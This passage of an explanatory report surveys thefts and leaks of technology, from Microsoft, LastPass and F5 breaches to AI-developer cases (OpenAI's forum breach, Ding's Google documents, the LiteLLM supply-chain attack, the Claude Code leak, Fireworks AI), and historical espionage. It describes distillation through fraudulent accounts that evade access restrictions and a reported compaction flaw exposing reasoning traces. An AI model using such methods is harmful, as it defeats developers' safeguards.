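| 10 years, such as an engineering design | 2021 | 2026 | 2031 |
| 25 years, such as a diplomatic report | 2006 | 2011 | 2016 |

These are worst cases, because an eavesdropper can decrypt only the traffic it recorded, and the public does not know how much any intelligence service has kept. The first machines will also be slow. If each key took a week, one machine would break about fifty a year, so its owner would have to choose targets carefully and would be more likely to pick a diplomat's messages than a shop's.

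Fingerprints have to stay secret longer than any of the secrets in the table because people cannot replace them. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which kept the background checks on federal employees, disclosed that intruders had copied the records of 21.5 million people. These included the fingerprints of 5.6 million, about five times the agency's first estimate. The agency said that thieves could do little with fingerprints at the time but that this might change. An American office can stop accepting fingerprints as proof of identity, so that nobody can use the stolen copies to get in. But the United States cannot prevent a foreign government that has the copies from comparing them with the prints it takes at its borders and recognising an American official who is travelling under another name.

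### Which of these harms did later hardening reduce?

Hardening helped Microsoft's customers most, because the thieves had stolen a key, which Microsoft invalidated on 24 June 2023. Within days it had also cleared stored data that might have kept forged passes working. Storm-0558 almost immediately began using fake emails to try to get back into the same mailboxes, which is good evidence that it had lost its access. Revocation also helped the investigators, because Microsoft's own systems no longer signed anything with the old key. Any pass signed with it had to be a forgery, so staff could search the logs for the group's activity. The group still had the emails it had already downloaded.

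LastPass's first round of hardening failed to prevent the worst theft, that of its vault backups. An intruder had taken source code, technical documents and some internal secrets in August 2022. The company scrapped the development system involved, built a new one and replaced the exposed secrets. On 15 September it told customers that the intruder had been active for only four days in August. According to Alberta OIPC's *LastPass Technologies Canada ULC*, a decision by the Canadian province's privacy regulator, the thief was copying the backups between 8 and 22 September. One of the copied files was dated 16 September, the day after the announcement.

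Toubba (2023) explained in *03-01-2023* that the thief used information from the August theft to choose the next target, a senior engineer whose credentials led to the backups. Replacing the exposed passwords could not take away the thief's knowledge of who had access to what.

The later measures may have worked better, since LastPass reported in March 2023 that it had seen no activity by the intruder after 26 October 2022, but they took a long time to complete. The ICO, which fined LastPass £1,228,283, found that the company had allowed senior staff to open business accounts from personal devices. It dated the end of the company's failings to 31 December 2024, when LastPass had finished giving employees separate work phones. This hardening protects passwords that customers have saved since the theft but not those in the copies stolen in 2022, and the cryptocurrency thefts continued after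 all of it was in place.

F5's customers benefited mainly from the October patches, which Help Net Security reported were working as intended. CISA ordered federal agencies to install the updates by 22 October 2025, according to Daily Security Review's *F5 Admits Hackers Stole BIG-IP Source Code and Undisclosed Vulnerabilities*, so agencies that complied were protected five months before anyone announced how serious the flaw was. Attackers may have got into some systems before the patch, so F5 published signs of compromise for customers to look for. F5 found that some attackers had tampered with the tool that checks whether a BIG-IP system is intact. F5's improvements to its own network protect future code, but the thieves can keep studying the code they stole.

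The harm from recorded traffic depends on when an organisation finishes replacing its encryption. Suppose attackers can break the old encryption from the end of 2041. If messages must stay secret for ten years, an organisation that finishes by the end of 2031 exposes nothing that still needs protection, while one that finishes at the end of 2035 exposes four years of messages. If messages must stay secret for 25 years, an organisation that finishes this month would still expose whatever eavesdroppers have recorded since the end of 2016.

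## What is known to have been taken from AI developers?

Since 2022, outsiders and employees have copied design discussions, hardware documents and millions of model outputs from leading AI developers, and Anthropic has published some of its own source code by mistake. Nobody has publicly confirmed that a thief took the weights of a leading developer's best model. These losses became public only through company statements, court cases and press reports, so there have probably been others.

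### The intruder in OpenAI's forum

In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and, according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*, also told the board. The breach became public in July 2024, when the *New York Times* reported it in an article that The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*.

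The executives kept the breach private because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not consider it a national security threat because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and the company did not inform the FBI.

The lack of customer data in the theft doesn't change how valuable the design details were to a rival. OpenAI's belief that the intruder was a private individual matters more, but nobody has published the evidence for it. Companies often struggle to establish who broke in and how, as Microsoft did with its stolen signing key. The FBI could have checked OpenAI's belief against its own intelligence. Even if OpenAI was right, its belief covered only the person who made the first copy, and that person could sell the copy or have it stolen.

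The account of the OpenAI breach comes entirely from two people who spoke to the *Times* anonymously, and later coverage repeats it. The OpenAI staff quoted in the article neither disputed nor described the breach. The article does not say when the intrusion happened or how many posts the intruder copied, and nobody has shown that anyone used the material.

### Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on preventing serious harm from future AI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. The *Times* dated the memo to after the breach. According to Aschenbrenner's account in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he wrote it and showed it to colleagues and a few of the company's leaders a few weeks before what he called a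 major security incident, then sent it to a couple of board members after the incident.

If the incident was the forum breach, Aschenbrenner had judged OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to protect its weights and key algorithmic secrets before he knew that anybody had got in. The *Times* reported that he had alluded to the breach on a podcast, which supports the view that the incident was the forum breach.

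Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI's leaders were unhappy that he had gone to the board and that he received an official warning. He also said that when OpenAI fired him in spring 2024, it told him the memo was a major reason. OpenAI's spokesperson Liz Bourgeois replied that his concerns "did not lead to his separation" and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) cites a report by the technology news site The Information that OpenAI fired him for allegedly leaking information to journalists. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a planning document with outside researchers after removing anything sensitive, and that OpenAI objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028.

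The dispute over his dismissal does not affect what the intruder took. His memo is useful as one insider's judgement of how exposed OpenAI was in 2023, though he later fell out with the company and in 2024 forecast that American developers would soon lose their main breakthroughs to China. The memo is not evidence that a foreign state got in.

OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, told the *Times* that the company began investing in security years before it released ChatGPT. By mid-2024 it had also set up a Safety and Security Committee whose members included Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency. These measures may well have protected later discussions, but not the forum posts, which had already been taken.

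### What could a rival have learned from the forum?

Nobody has published the posts, so their contents can only be inferred. The best clue is the date. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and its technical report withheld the model's size and architecture, the computing power used, the training data and the training method. Employees who discussed their latest work in the preceding weeks probably mentioned some of these details.

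A rival would probably have gained most from learning which ideas had failed. Developers try many ideas on small models before they commit to a large training run, and they rarely publish the failures. A few posts about abandoned approaches could save a competitor months of experiments. Posts about what worked could do the same, even without details, because a team that knows a method works at large scale can use its computers to get it working without first testing whether it can.

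The posts probably did not contain a full recipe. Colleagues on a shared project leave out what they all know, and exact settings are usually in the code, which the intruder did not get.

The forum may also have helped with further break-ins. Posts about a project reveal who works on it, and the LastPass thief used that kind of knowledge to reach the customers' vaults. Employees also sometimes paste passwords or access keys into messages. If the intruder found any, OpenAI could have made them worthless by replacing them, and they may be the only stolen items for which that was possible.

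The danger to the public was probably small at the time. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told the *Times* in mid-2024 that it would "probably not" be hugely harmful to society if somebody else owned her company's latest technology. She said it might speed up a bad actor later, but called this speculative. She was talking about the models of 2024, and her company sells them. The more likely harm was that OpenAI lost part of its lead, and that harm shrank as newer methods replaced the ones its staff had been discussing.

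### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

The case of Linwei Ding is much better documented, because prosecutors had to prove what he took. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded them to his own computer.

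The documents described the hardware and software Google uses to run its AI, not the models themselves. They covered the design of its Tensor Processing Units, chips Google develops for AI, and its systems built from graphics processors, the chips most other AI developers use. They also covered a special network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) noted that Google meant some of the chip designs to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and to reduce its need for Nvidia's chips.

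Ding planned to use this knowledge commercially. In mid-2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and in 2023 he founded his own, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Business Today (2026) reports that prosecutors cited documents about plans to replicate Google's computing platform and upgrade it for China's needs.

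It is less clear whether anyone else received the files. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) quotes his lawyer saying at the trial that Ding "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them". A defence lawyer's statement is not proof, but the Justice Department's own account of the verdict describes plans and sales pitches without mentioning a handover of the documents or a machine built from them.

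In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intention to benefit a foreign government. On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, upheld the theft counts but threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Many descriptions of the case are out of date and still include the espionage convictions.

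On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The espionage ruling settles only what prosecutors proved about Ding's intentions. Other people may still have seen the files, since a thief can lose control of a document without meaning to help anybody.

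In October 2026 the US government moved against his backers by imposing sanctions on five Chinese entities: Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, two funds that MiraclePlus manages, and a partnership owned by one of the funds. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reported that Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. These restrictions may make it harder for Zhisuan to raise money for a supercomputer, but they don't affect any copies of the documents.

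Google can revoke almost nothing Ding took. It could close his cloud account, and investigators could seize his computers, but neither step rules out another copy. By the time Ding downloaded the files in December 2023, the first of them had been in his private account for about nineteen months. Google also can't alter the chips already running in its data centres. It can only make the stolen designs less valuable by moving on to newer ones.

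Ding had legitimate access to the documents he copied, so better defences against hackers would not have stopped him. Limits on what each employee can open and alarms on bulk copying might have.

### Mercor and the secrets held by suppliers

AI developers also hand valuable information to other companies. Mercor recruits experts in fields from medicine to literature to help produce training data, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026).

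In March 2026 attackers got the login of a maintainer of LiteLLM, a free library that programmers use to connect their software to many AI models. They used it to publish two malicious versions of the library, which were available for about 40 minutes, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. The malicious versions affected thousands of firms, and Mercor confirmed at the start of April that it was one of them, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*.

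Mercor has confirmed little else. Fortune reported that the breach "may have exposed" sensitive company and user data. The hacking group Lapsus$ made its own claims, but Mercor has not confirmed the full extent of the loss. Reports that the attackers got AI developers' datasets and details of secret projects are also unconfirmed. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) made the strongest claim, presenting the training methods behind the leading language models as exposed, though its headline called them only "at risk".

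Mercor's customers took the possibility seriously. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely while it investigated. OpenAI kept its projects going but began checking whether any of its training data had leaked, and The Next Web reported that Anthropic was investigating too. These steps would be prudent whether or not anything had leaked, so they are weak evidence that it had.

If the attackers did get customers' projects, the loss could be considerable, judging by what Mercor sells. Expert tasks and the instructions for marking the answers would reveal which skills a developer was trying to improve and what it counted as a good answer. A rival could copy the approach or train its own model on the tasks. Training data is easier to use than a design discussion because the thief does not have to work out how to apply it.

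Companies hit through LiteLLM could remove the poisoned versions and replace any passwords and keys the attackers might have seen. They could not retrieve stolen personal data, and a class action over the Mercor breach covers more than 40,000 people. Meta's pause limited what could be stolen from Mercor later. Hardening Meta's own servers would not have protected files it had already given to a supplier.

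### Claude Code, published by accident

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, its AI tool for programmers, with a 59.8-megabyte source map. A source map is a file that links the compressed program users download to the readable code its programmers wrote. According to Trend Micro, a security company, the software Anthropic used to build the program creates source maps by default. Anthropic's packaging settings should have excluded the file but did not, so everyone who installed the new version received the source code.

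The code contained the harness, the software that turns Claude, the underlying model, into a working agent, for example by controlling what Claude sees and what it can do on the user's computer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* highlighted a "dreaming" function for consolidating tasks. Competitors could study how a leading company had solved problems they were also working on. The code did not include Claude's weights, and Anthropic said the leak exposed no customer data or credentials.

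Anthropic withdrew the release, but within hours other people had put copies in thousands of places on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. Anthropic then sent GitHub a takedown notice under American copyright law. GitHub initially applied the notice to a network of about 8,100 repositories, or project pages. Anthropic soon narrowed it to one repository and 96 copies of it, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. The Decoder's figure of more than 8,000 removed copies, which came from the *Wall Street Journal*, seems to describe the notice before Anthropic narrowed it.

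Meanwhile a Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to rewrite the core of the program in Python. The result, Claw-Code, grew faster than any earlier project on GitHub, according to heise online's *Claude Code Leak*, and about 100,000 users bookmarked it. Its creators maintain that they developed it independently and that it contains none of Anthropic's files.

It is legally unclear whether Anthropic could have Claw-Code removed. Copyright protects the code a programmer writes but not the ideas behind it, so a competitor may write a new program that does the same things. But a translation of someone else's code can still infringe, and Claw-Code's own description acknowledges that the leak is part of its background. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, an analysis on the legal blog IPKat, pointed out that such disclaimers have no effect on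 takedown notices. AI also wrote some of the original code, and it is unclear how far copyright covers such code.

Thousands of programmers had the code within a day, and anyone who read it can describe or reproduce its techniques, so a win in court would remove one more copy but not that knowledge. This is the widest of the known leaks, since every competitor, government and criminal had the same chance to download the code. According to Trend Micro, criminals later used the leak as bait to spread malicious software.

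Anthropic controls the tool, so it could at least make the leaked code less useful to attackers by fixing weaknesses and shipping new versions. But attackers can still study any code it keeps from the leaked version, as with F5's stolen code. The company had also exposed internal details earlier that month in what Trend Micro calls the "Mythos" leak, so better release checks would have been worthwhile.

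### Model outputs collected for distillation

A rival can train a model to imitate some of a stronger model's abilities without breaking into the developer's systems or obtaining the weights or code. In this process, called distillation, the rival sends the stronger model large numbers of questions, records the answers and trains its own model on them. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model against the competitor's terms, often while hiding who they are.

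Just Security reported that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a single account might not have stood out from a busy customer's. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek's employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect outputs systematically.

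The US government then made similar accusations. In April, a White House memo described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mainly in China, and the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory accusing six companies of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. The six were the three companies Anthropic had named plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the extraction, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

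These accusations come from the companies' competitors and a rival government, and the public cannot inspect the account records behind them. But the figures are specific and several sources describe the same practice, so large-scale collection very likely took place. It is much less certain how much this collection improved the Chinese models. According to CyberScoop, the agencies wrote that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. Counts of accounts and tokens cannot establish that, because they measure what the companies collected, not how much worse their models would have been without it.

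Anthropic can block an account as soon as it detects the abuse, but the rival keeps the outputs it has already collected. Once the rival has trained a model on them, it no longer needs them. Several of the companies named in the advisory also publish their models' weights, so whatever a model learned from Claude or GPT can spread further.

Blocking still protects future models. A rival that wants to imitate the next version of Claude has to collect its outputs after release, which will be harder if Anthropic has learned to recognise the pattern. Michael Kratsios, the White House official behind the April memo, argued on similar grounds that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

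Detection cannot completely prevent distillation, because a company that sells a model has to send its outputs to customers. Developers can hold back the most useful part, the model's reasoning before it answers. But in October 2026, researchers at the security company Xint reported a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses long conversations so that a model can continue them. They moved OpenAI's reasoning traces from one model to another. Townsend (2026) explained in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that this could make distillation cheaper. This was a demonstration, and nobody is known to have used the flaw to build a rival model.

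### Has anybody stolen model weights?

As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights, according to the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of AI risks by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

Weights had also leaked in other ways by then. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving its LLaMA models to approved researchers, somebody posted the weights publicly online. In January 2024 Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a version of one of Mistral's older models. In both cases the developer had chosen to share the weights with outsiders, so neither was an example of thieves defeating a company's security.

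The lack of a confirmed theft is only modest evidence that none has happened. OpenAI did not tell the public about the forum breach for more than a year, and might never have done so if the *Times* had not reported it. The intruders at F5 were in its network for at least a year before the company noticed. A state that had copied a leading model would also have good reason to keep the theft secret. However, model weights are large files, so stealing them is more likely to leave traces than stealing ideas.

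The closest thing to a change in 2026 was a breach at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Its first notice, on 9 October, acknowledged that someone had accessed internal secrets but reported no sign that account or model data had leaked, according to a Chinese-language report by 杨 (2026), *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*. A month later the company said the breach had also affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" belonging to a limited number of customers, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The Chinese report describes the incomplete models as unfinished model weights.

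Attackers breached Fireworks twice, in early October with internal Fireworks credentials and on 24 October through a cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines. Fireworks linked the first breach to a criminal group. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, described the group as financially motivated. Fireworks said the attacks were part of a wave of break-ins by criminals who steal access to AI models and resell it, so the group may not have been after the model weights.

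This is a confirmed breach involving model weights, but it doesn't overturn the December 2025 picture. "Affected" could mean that the attackers copied the files or only that they could open them. Fireworks' customers commonly use models with public weights, so the unfinished models were probably adapted versions of those, and a thief would have gained only the customer's adaptations. No evidence connects the breach to a leading developer's own model.

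Fireworks revoked the compromised credentials, moved training work to a more isolated environment and has seen no further successful intrusion into its customer systems since 25 October. The new credentials protect customers' accounts, but any copies the attackers may have made of the unfinished models will still run.

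## How much do rivals gain from stolen technology, and for how long?

Nobody has measured what rivals gained from the secrets that leaked from AI developers. Two older cases of espionage between states are much better documented. Economists have the East German secret police's log of the reports its spies sent from Western companies, and historians have Soviet and American records of how spies helped Stalin get an atomic bomb. In both cases the thieves gained substantially but still had to do most of the work themselves.

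### The Stasi's reports and East German productivity

The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, collected technical documents and samples from informants in the West, many of them middle-ranking engineers, and passed them to state-owned factories and research institutes. A Western trade embargo made it hard for East Germany to buy the same technology openly. Stasi staff logged each item in a database named SIRA, with the date, the source and some keywords. The database, which survived the end of the regime only by luck, lists 189,725 items received between 1968 and 1989.

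*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) used this log to estimate what the spying was worth. Their earlier working paper (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) details the method. They assigned as many of the 2,000 most common keywords as they could to 16 branches of industry, so that an item tagged "Microelectronics" counted as a report on computers and electronics. This let them classify about 152,000 items, about 100,000 of them in computers and electronics.

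They then calculated total factor productivity, the part of output that the number of workers and the amount of capital (machinery, buildings and so on) cannot explain. Its growth in an industry is

growth in output per worker − 0.33 × growth in capital per worker,

where 0.33 is a conventional figure for capital's share of income. For each industry, they compared the number of reports that arrived over three years, relative to output, with the change over the next three years in the ratio of West German to East German productivity. They allowed for patents on both sides, for the size of the gap at the start and for lasting differences between industries. When an industry received 1.4 more reports per million euros of output, a typical difference, the ratio fell by about 7 per cent more.

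This result would be misleading if the Stasi had spied hardest in industries that were about to catch up anyway. Glitz and Meyersson therefore repeated the calculation using only informants already active in 1970, whom the Stasi could not have recruited with later plans in mind, and got a somewhat larger effect. They also looked for the same pattern between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, which did not receive the Stasi's reports, and found no reliable sign of it.

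Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without the spying, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. Their working paper puts East German industrial productivity at about 35 per cent of the West German level in 1989, so by this estimate it would have been about 30 per cent without espionage. The working paper put the difference at about 6 per cent, less than half the published estimate, so neither figure is precise.

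Even the lower estimate implies about €4.6 billion of extra industrial output in 1988, in 1995 prices. The Stasi's foreign branch had an annual operating budget of 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks. That budget excludes what the factories spent turning documents into products, but the return was probably still very high.

Most of the items the Stasi graded probably contributed little. Assessors gave their top mark to 2.8 per cent of them, and Glitz and Meyersson found that each of these had about seventy times the effect of an average report. The marks are an imperfect guide, since items with poor marks seemed to help more than those with middling ones. But if a few good documents can matter more than thousands of ordinary ones, the number of pages taken in a theft such as Linwei Ding's at Google is a poor measure of the damage.

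### How long the East German gain lasted

The productivity data ends in 1989 and East Germany ceased to exist a year later, so nobody could observe how long the gain lasted. But the working paper's estimates imply a rate at which it would have faded. If an East German industry's productivity was 1 per cent higher at the start of a three-year period, it grew about 0.5 per cent less over that period. About half of any gain from stolen knowledge would therefore have disappeared within three years, presumably because an industry without the reports would have had more catching up to do and would have done some of it by other means.

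Three years of reports added about 4 per cent to productivity on average. If half of each gain fades over the following three years, a steady flow of reports raises productivity by 4 per cent after three years, 6 per cent after six and 7 per cent after nine, levelling off at about 8 per cent. Once the reports stop, the gain falls to 4 per cent after three years and 2 per cent after six. These figures are rough, and errors in the productivity data would make gains seem to fade faster than they did, but they suggest that East Germany needed new reports to keep its gains.

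East Germany had also come to do less research of its own. An industry that received 1.4 more reports per million euros of output filed about 0.16 fewer patent applications per million euros over the next three years, a fall equal to half the East German average. Part of this may be because a factory copying a Western process has nothing new to patent. But the historian Kristie Macrakis had already concluded from the Stasi's files that stealing technology crowded out East Germany's own innovation. Meyersson, quoted by OODA Loop, described espionage as "a way to keep up" rather than a strategy for leading.

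West German productivity in electronics, the industry the Stasi targeted most, rose from about 4.8 times the East German level in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that it would have been 6.6 times without the spying.

### What Fuchs and the others gave Moscow

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British atomic team, worked in New York in 1944 on gaseous diffusion, a way of separating the kind of uranium used in bombs. He was then at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, until June 1946. He sent the Soviet Union extensive data on both projects, according to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. David Greenglass, an army machinist at Los Alamos, supplied sketches of his work on moulds for the bomb's explosive lenses, which squeeze the plutonium inwards. Allan Nunn May, a British physicist, handed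 over samples of uranium. In October 1945 Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet project, received a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*.

Fuchs also told the Soviet physicists about a problem they could not have discovered for themselves, because they had no plutonium to test. Some plutonium atoms split spontaneously, so a bomb that fires two pieces together would blow itself apart too early. David Holloway, who wrote a standard history of the Soviet project, called this intelligence "very important" in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). The Soviet Union based its first bomb on the American design. The bomb's chief designer, Yulii Khariton, told Holloway that he and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, chose to copy it because they were under pressure to finish quickly.

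The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that Fuchs, Greenglass, May and Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The committee had no Soviet records and reasoned instead that the American project would have been at least 18 months further along if the Americans had known early in the war what the Soviet Union knew by the end of 1945. MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular account, says that historians put the gain at one to two years.

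American forecasts offer a rough check on how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union. A 1946 estimate, described in Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, predicted a Soviet bomb in five years, around 1951. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, about two years earlier. Espionage may not explain the whole difference, because Americans also misjudged other things, such as how much uranium the Soviet Union would find.

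The committee probably overestimated one part of the saving. The United States had built three plants to separate uranium, each by a different process, before it knew that gaseous diffusion was the best. The committee thought Fuchs had spared the Soviet Union such costly false leads. According to Holloway, however, the Soviet Union also "pursued every path", and it did not produce highly enriched uranium until 1951.

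Soviet veterans later disputed how much credit the spies deserved. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov rejected the claim that intelligence officers rather than physicists had produced the bomb. Both groups had reputations to defend. Holloway thinks the physicists could have built a bomb without the intelligence, but more slowly.

The Soviet project was also short of uranium, not just designs. In 1945 Soviet specialists found 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, and Kurchatov said it saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. That year is not much less than the committee's estimate of the time saved by all four men.

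### What later American secrecy could still protect

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy knew of no successful atomic espionage against the United States after mid-1946. If that was right, the Americans had stopped the spying, but Moscow already had a plan of the bomb. Fuchs returned to Britain and continued as a senior atomic scientist until his arrest in early 1950, so American precautions did not cover what he learned there. The committee's count was also incomplete, since historians identified another Manhattan Project spy, Seborer, only after 70 years, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* (2019).

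Secrecy could still protect later inventions. The Americans worked out the Teller–Ulam design, the modern hydrogen bomb, in 1951, five years after Fuchs had left Los Alamos. But Soviet physicists arrived at a form of it only a year after developing their own hydrogen weapon, the Sloika. Physics Today's *The Secret of the Soviet Hydrogen Bomb* argues that the Sloika was crucial to that step. Secrecy may have delayed the Soviets, but by then their weapons programme could make its own discoveries.

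The bombing of Hiroshima showed that atomic bombs worked, and no secrecy could hide that. The Soviet project was a laboratory effort until August 1945, when Stalin made it a crash programme two weeks after the bombing. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it in some way. Intelligence alone had not produced that commitment. A British report that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but the Soviet leadership did nothing with it for months, partly because Beria suspected a trap.

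### Skills that documents do not carry

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who study the social side of technology, argue that knowing how to build a nuclear weapon depends largely on tacit knowledge. *Learning to Build the Bomb*, in Physics Today, gives their definitions. Explicit knowledge can be written down in words or symbols, so a thief can copy it in a document or computer file. Tacit knowledge has not been put into words, and perhaps cannot be, and people learn it through practice and by working with those who already have it.

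MacKenzie and Spinardi's main evidence is how badly the first designers misjudged the task. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, expected that making enough plutonium or enriched uranium would be hard, but that turning it into a bomb would be fairly easy. As MacKenzie and Spinardi recounted in The Independent, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because its work would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them solving engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, a thief with the plans still has to develop much of that engineering skill from scratch.

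The Soviet record gives this argument some support. Beria had a detailed plan in October 1945, but the Soviet Union didn't test a bomb until almost four years later, whereas Los Alamos had needed a little over two years from its opening to its first test. But the Soviet Union was recovering from a devastating war, was short of uranium, and had to shut its first plutonium reactor for a year. The delay is therefore better evidence of how hard it was to make plutonium than of whether the designers could follow the plans.

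In the 1960s, however, America's Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a credible bomb from unclassified material, and they succeeded, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. This is good evidence that able people can do without much of the designers' tacit knowledge, at least on paper. The physicists did not have to build the bomb or make its plutonium, so we learn little from the experiment about manufacturing skills.

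A state can also gain tacit knowledge by bringing in the people who have it. The Soviet Union took about 200 people from Germany for work connected with its atomic project. One of them, Nikolaus Riehl, had produced uranium metal for the Germans and became a key figure in a Soviet plant that did the same. Pontecorvo's flight gave Moscow a first-rate physicist as well as whatever he remembered.

### Stolen designs and Chinese fighter jets

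Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that copying advanced weapons has become much harder. Before the First World War, Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. Modern jet fighters are so complex that China was still struggling to match American ones, despite industrial espionage and reverse engineering (taking a product apart to learn how it was made). They conclude that imitation no longer saves time or money.

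Their explanation is that many small faults can each ruin an aircraft, and that having a design does not mean knowing how to find and fix them. In War on the Rocks, they gave software as an example. At 5.9 defects per thousand lines, a million lines of code would contain 5,900 defects, and a modern fighter runs on millions of lines. A thief who copied the finished code would also get the corrections. But a thief who changed the engine, the sensors or the airframe would have to find a new set of faults, without the original engineers' experience of finding the old ones.

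Other sources give espionage a larger role. In testimony printed in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, a witness attributed China's better weapons mainly to improved manufacturing combined with access to foreign technology, some of it obtained through espionage. He added that, outside a few areas such as missiles, China's own applied research could not yet produce modern weapons. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) likewise says that the Chinese military puts most of its technical effort into using inventions from elsewhere.

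These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Gilli and Gilli ask whether theft let China catch up with the United States, while the others ask whether it made Chinese weapons better than they would otherwise have been. East German electronics shows that theft can improve a country's technology without letting it catch up. The claim that imitation saves no time or money is harder to accept, since it would mean that China had gained nothing from decades of effort. Even a second-best fighter matters to a country that might have to fight China if it arrives five years early.

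Recent evidence from trade also suggests that thieves gain modestly even when their victims lose a lot. Kao and Tadepalli (2026), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, collected 164 publicly known cases of espionage against American firms, 80 per cent of which benefited China. Revenue and research spending at the targeted firms fell by about 40 per cent within five years, and the effects lasted for up to ten. Firms whose secrets never reached the intended recipient, usually because the thief was caught in time, saw no such fall, which makes it more likely that the theft itself did the damage. Kao and Tadepalli found no evidence that China gained a larger share of export markets in the affected industries.

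It is unclear where the lost revenue went. Chinese firms may have sold more at home, which export figures would not show. The export comparison is also weaker than the comparison between firms, because Chinese exports rose even in industries where the spying had failed.

### When a rival no longer needs the copy

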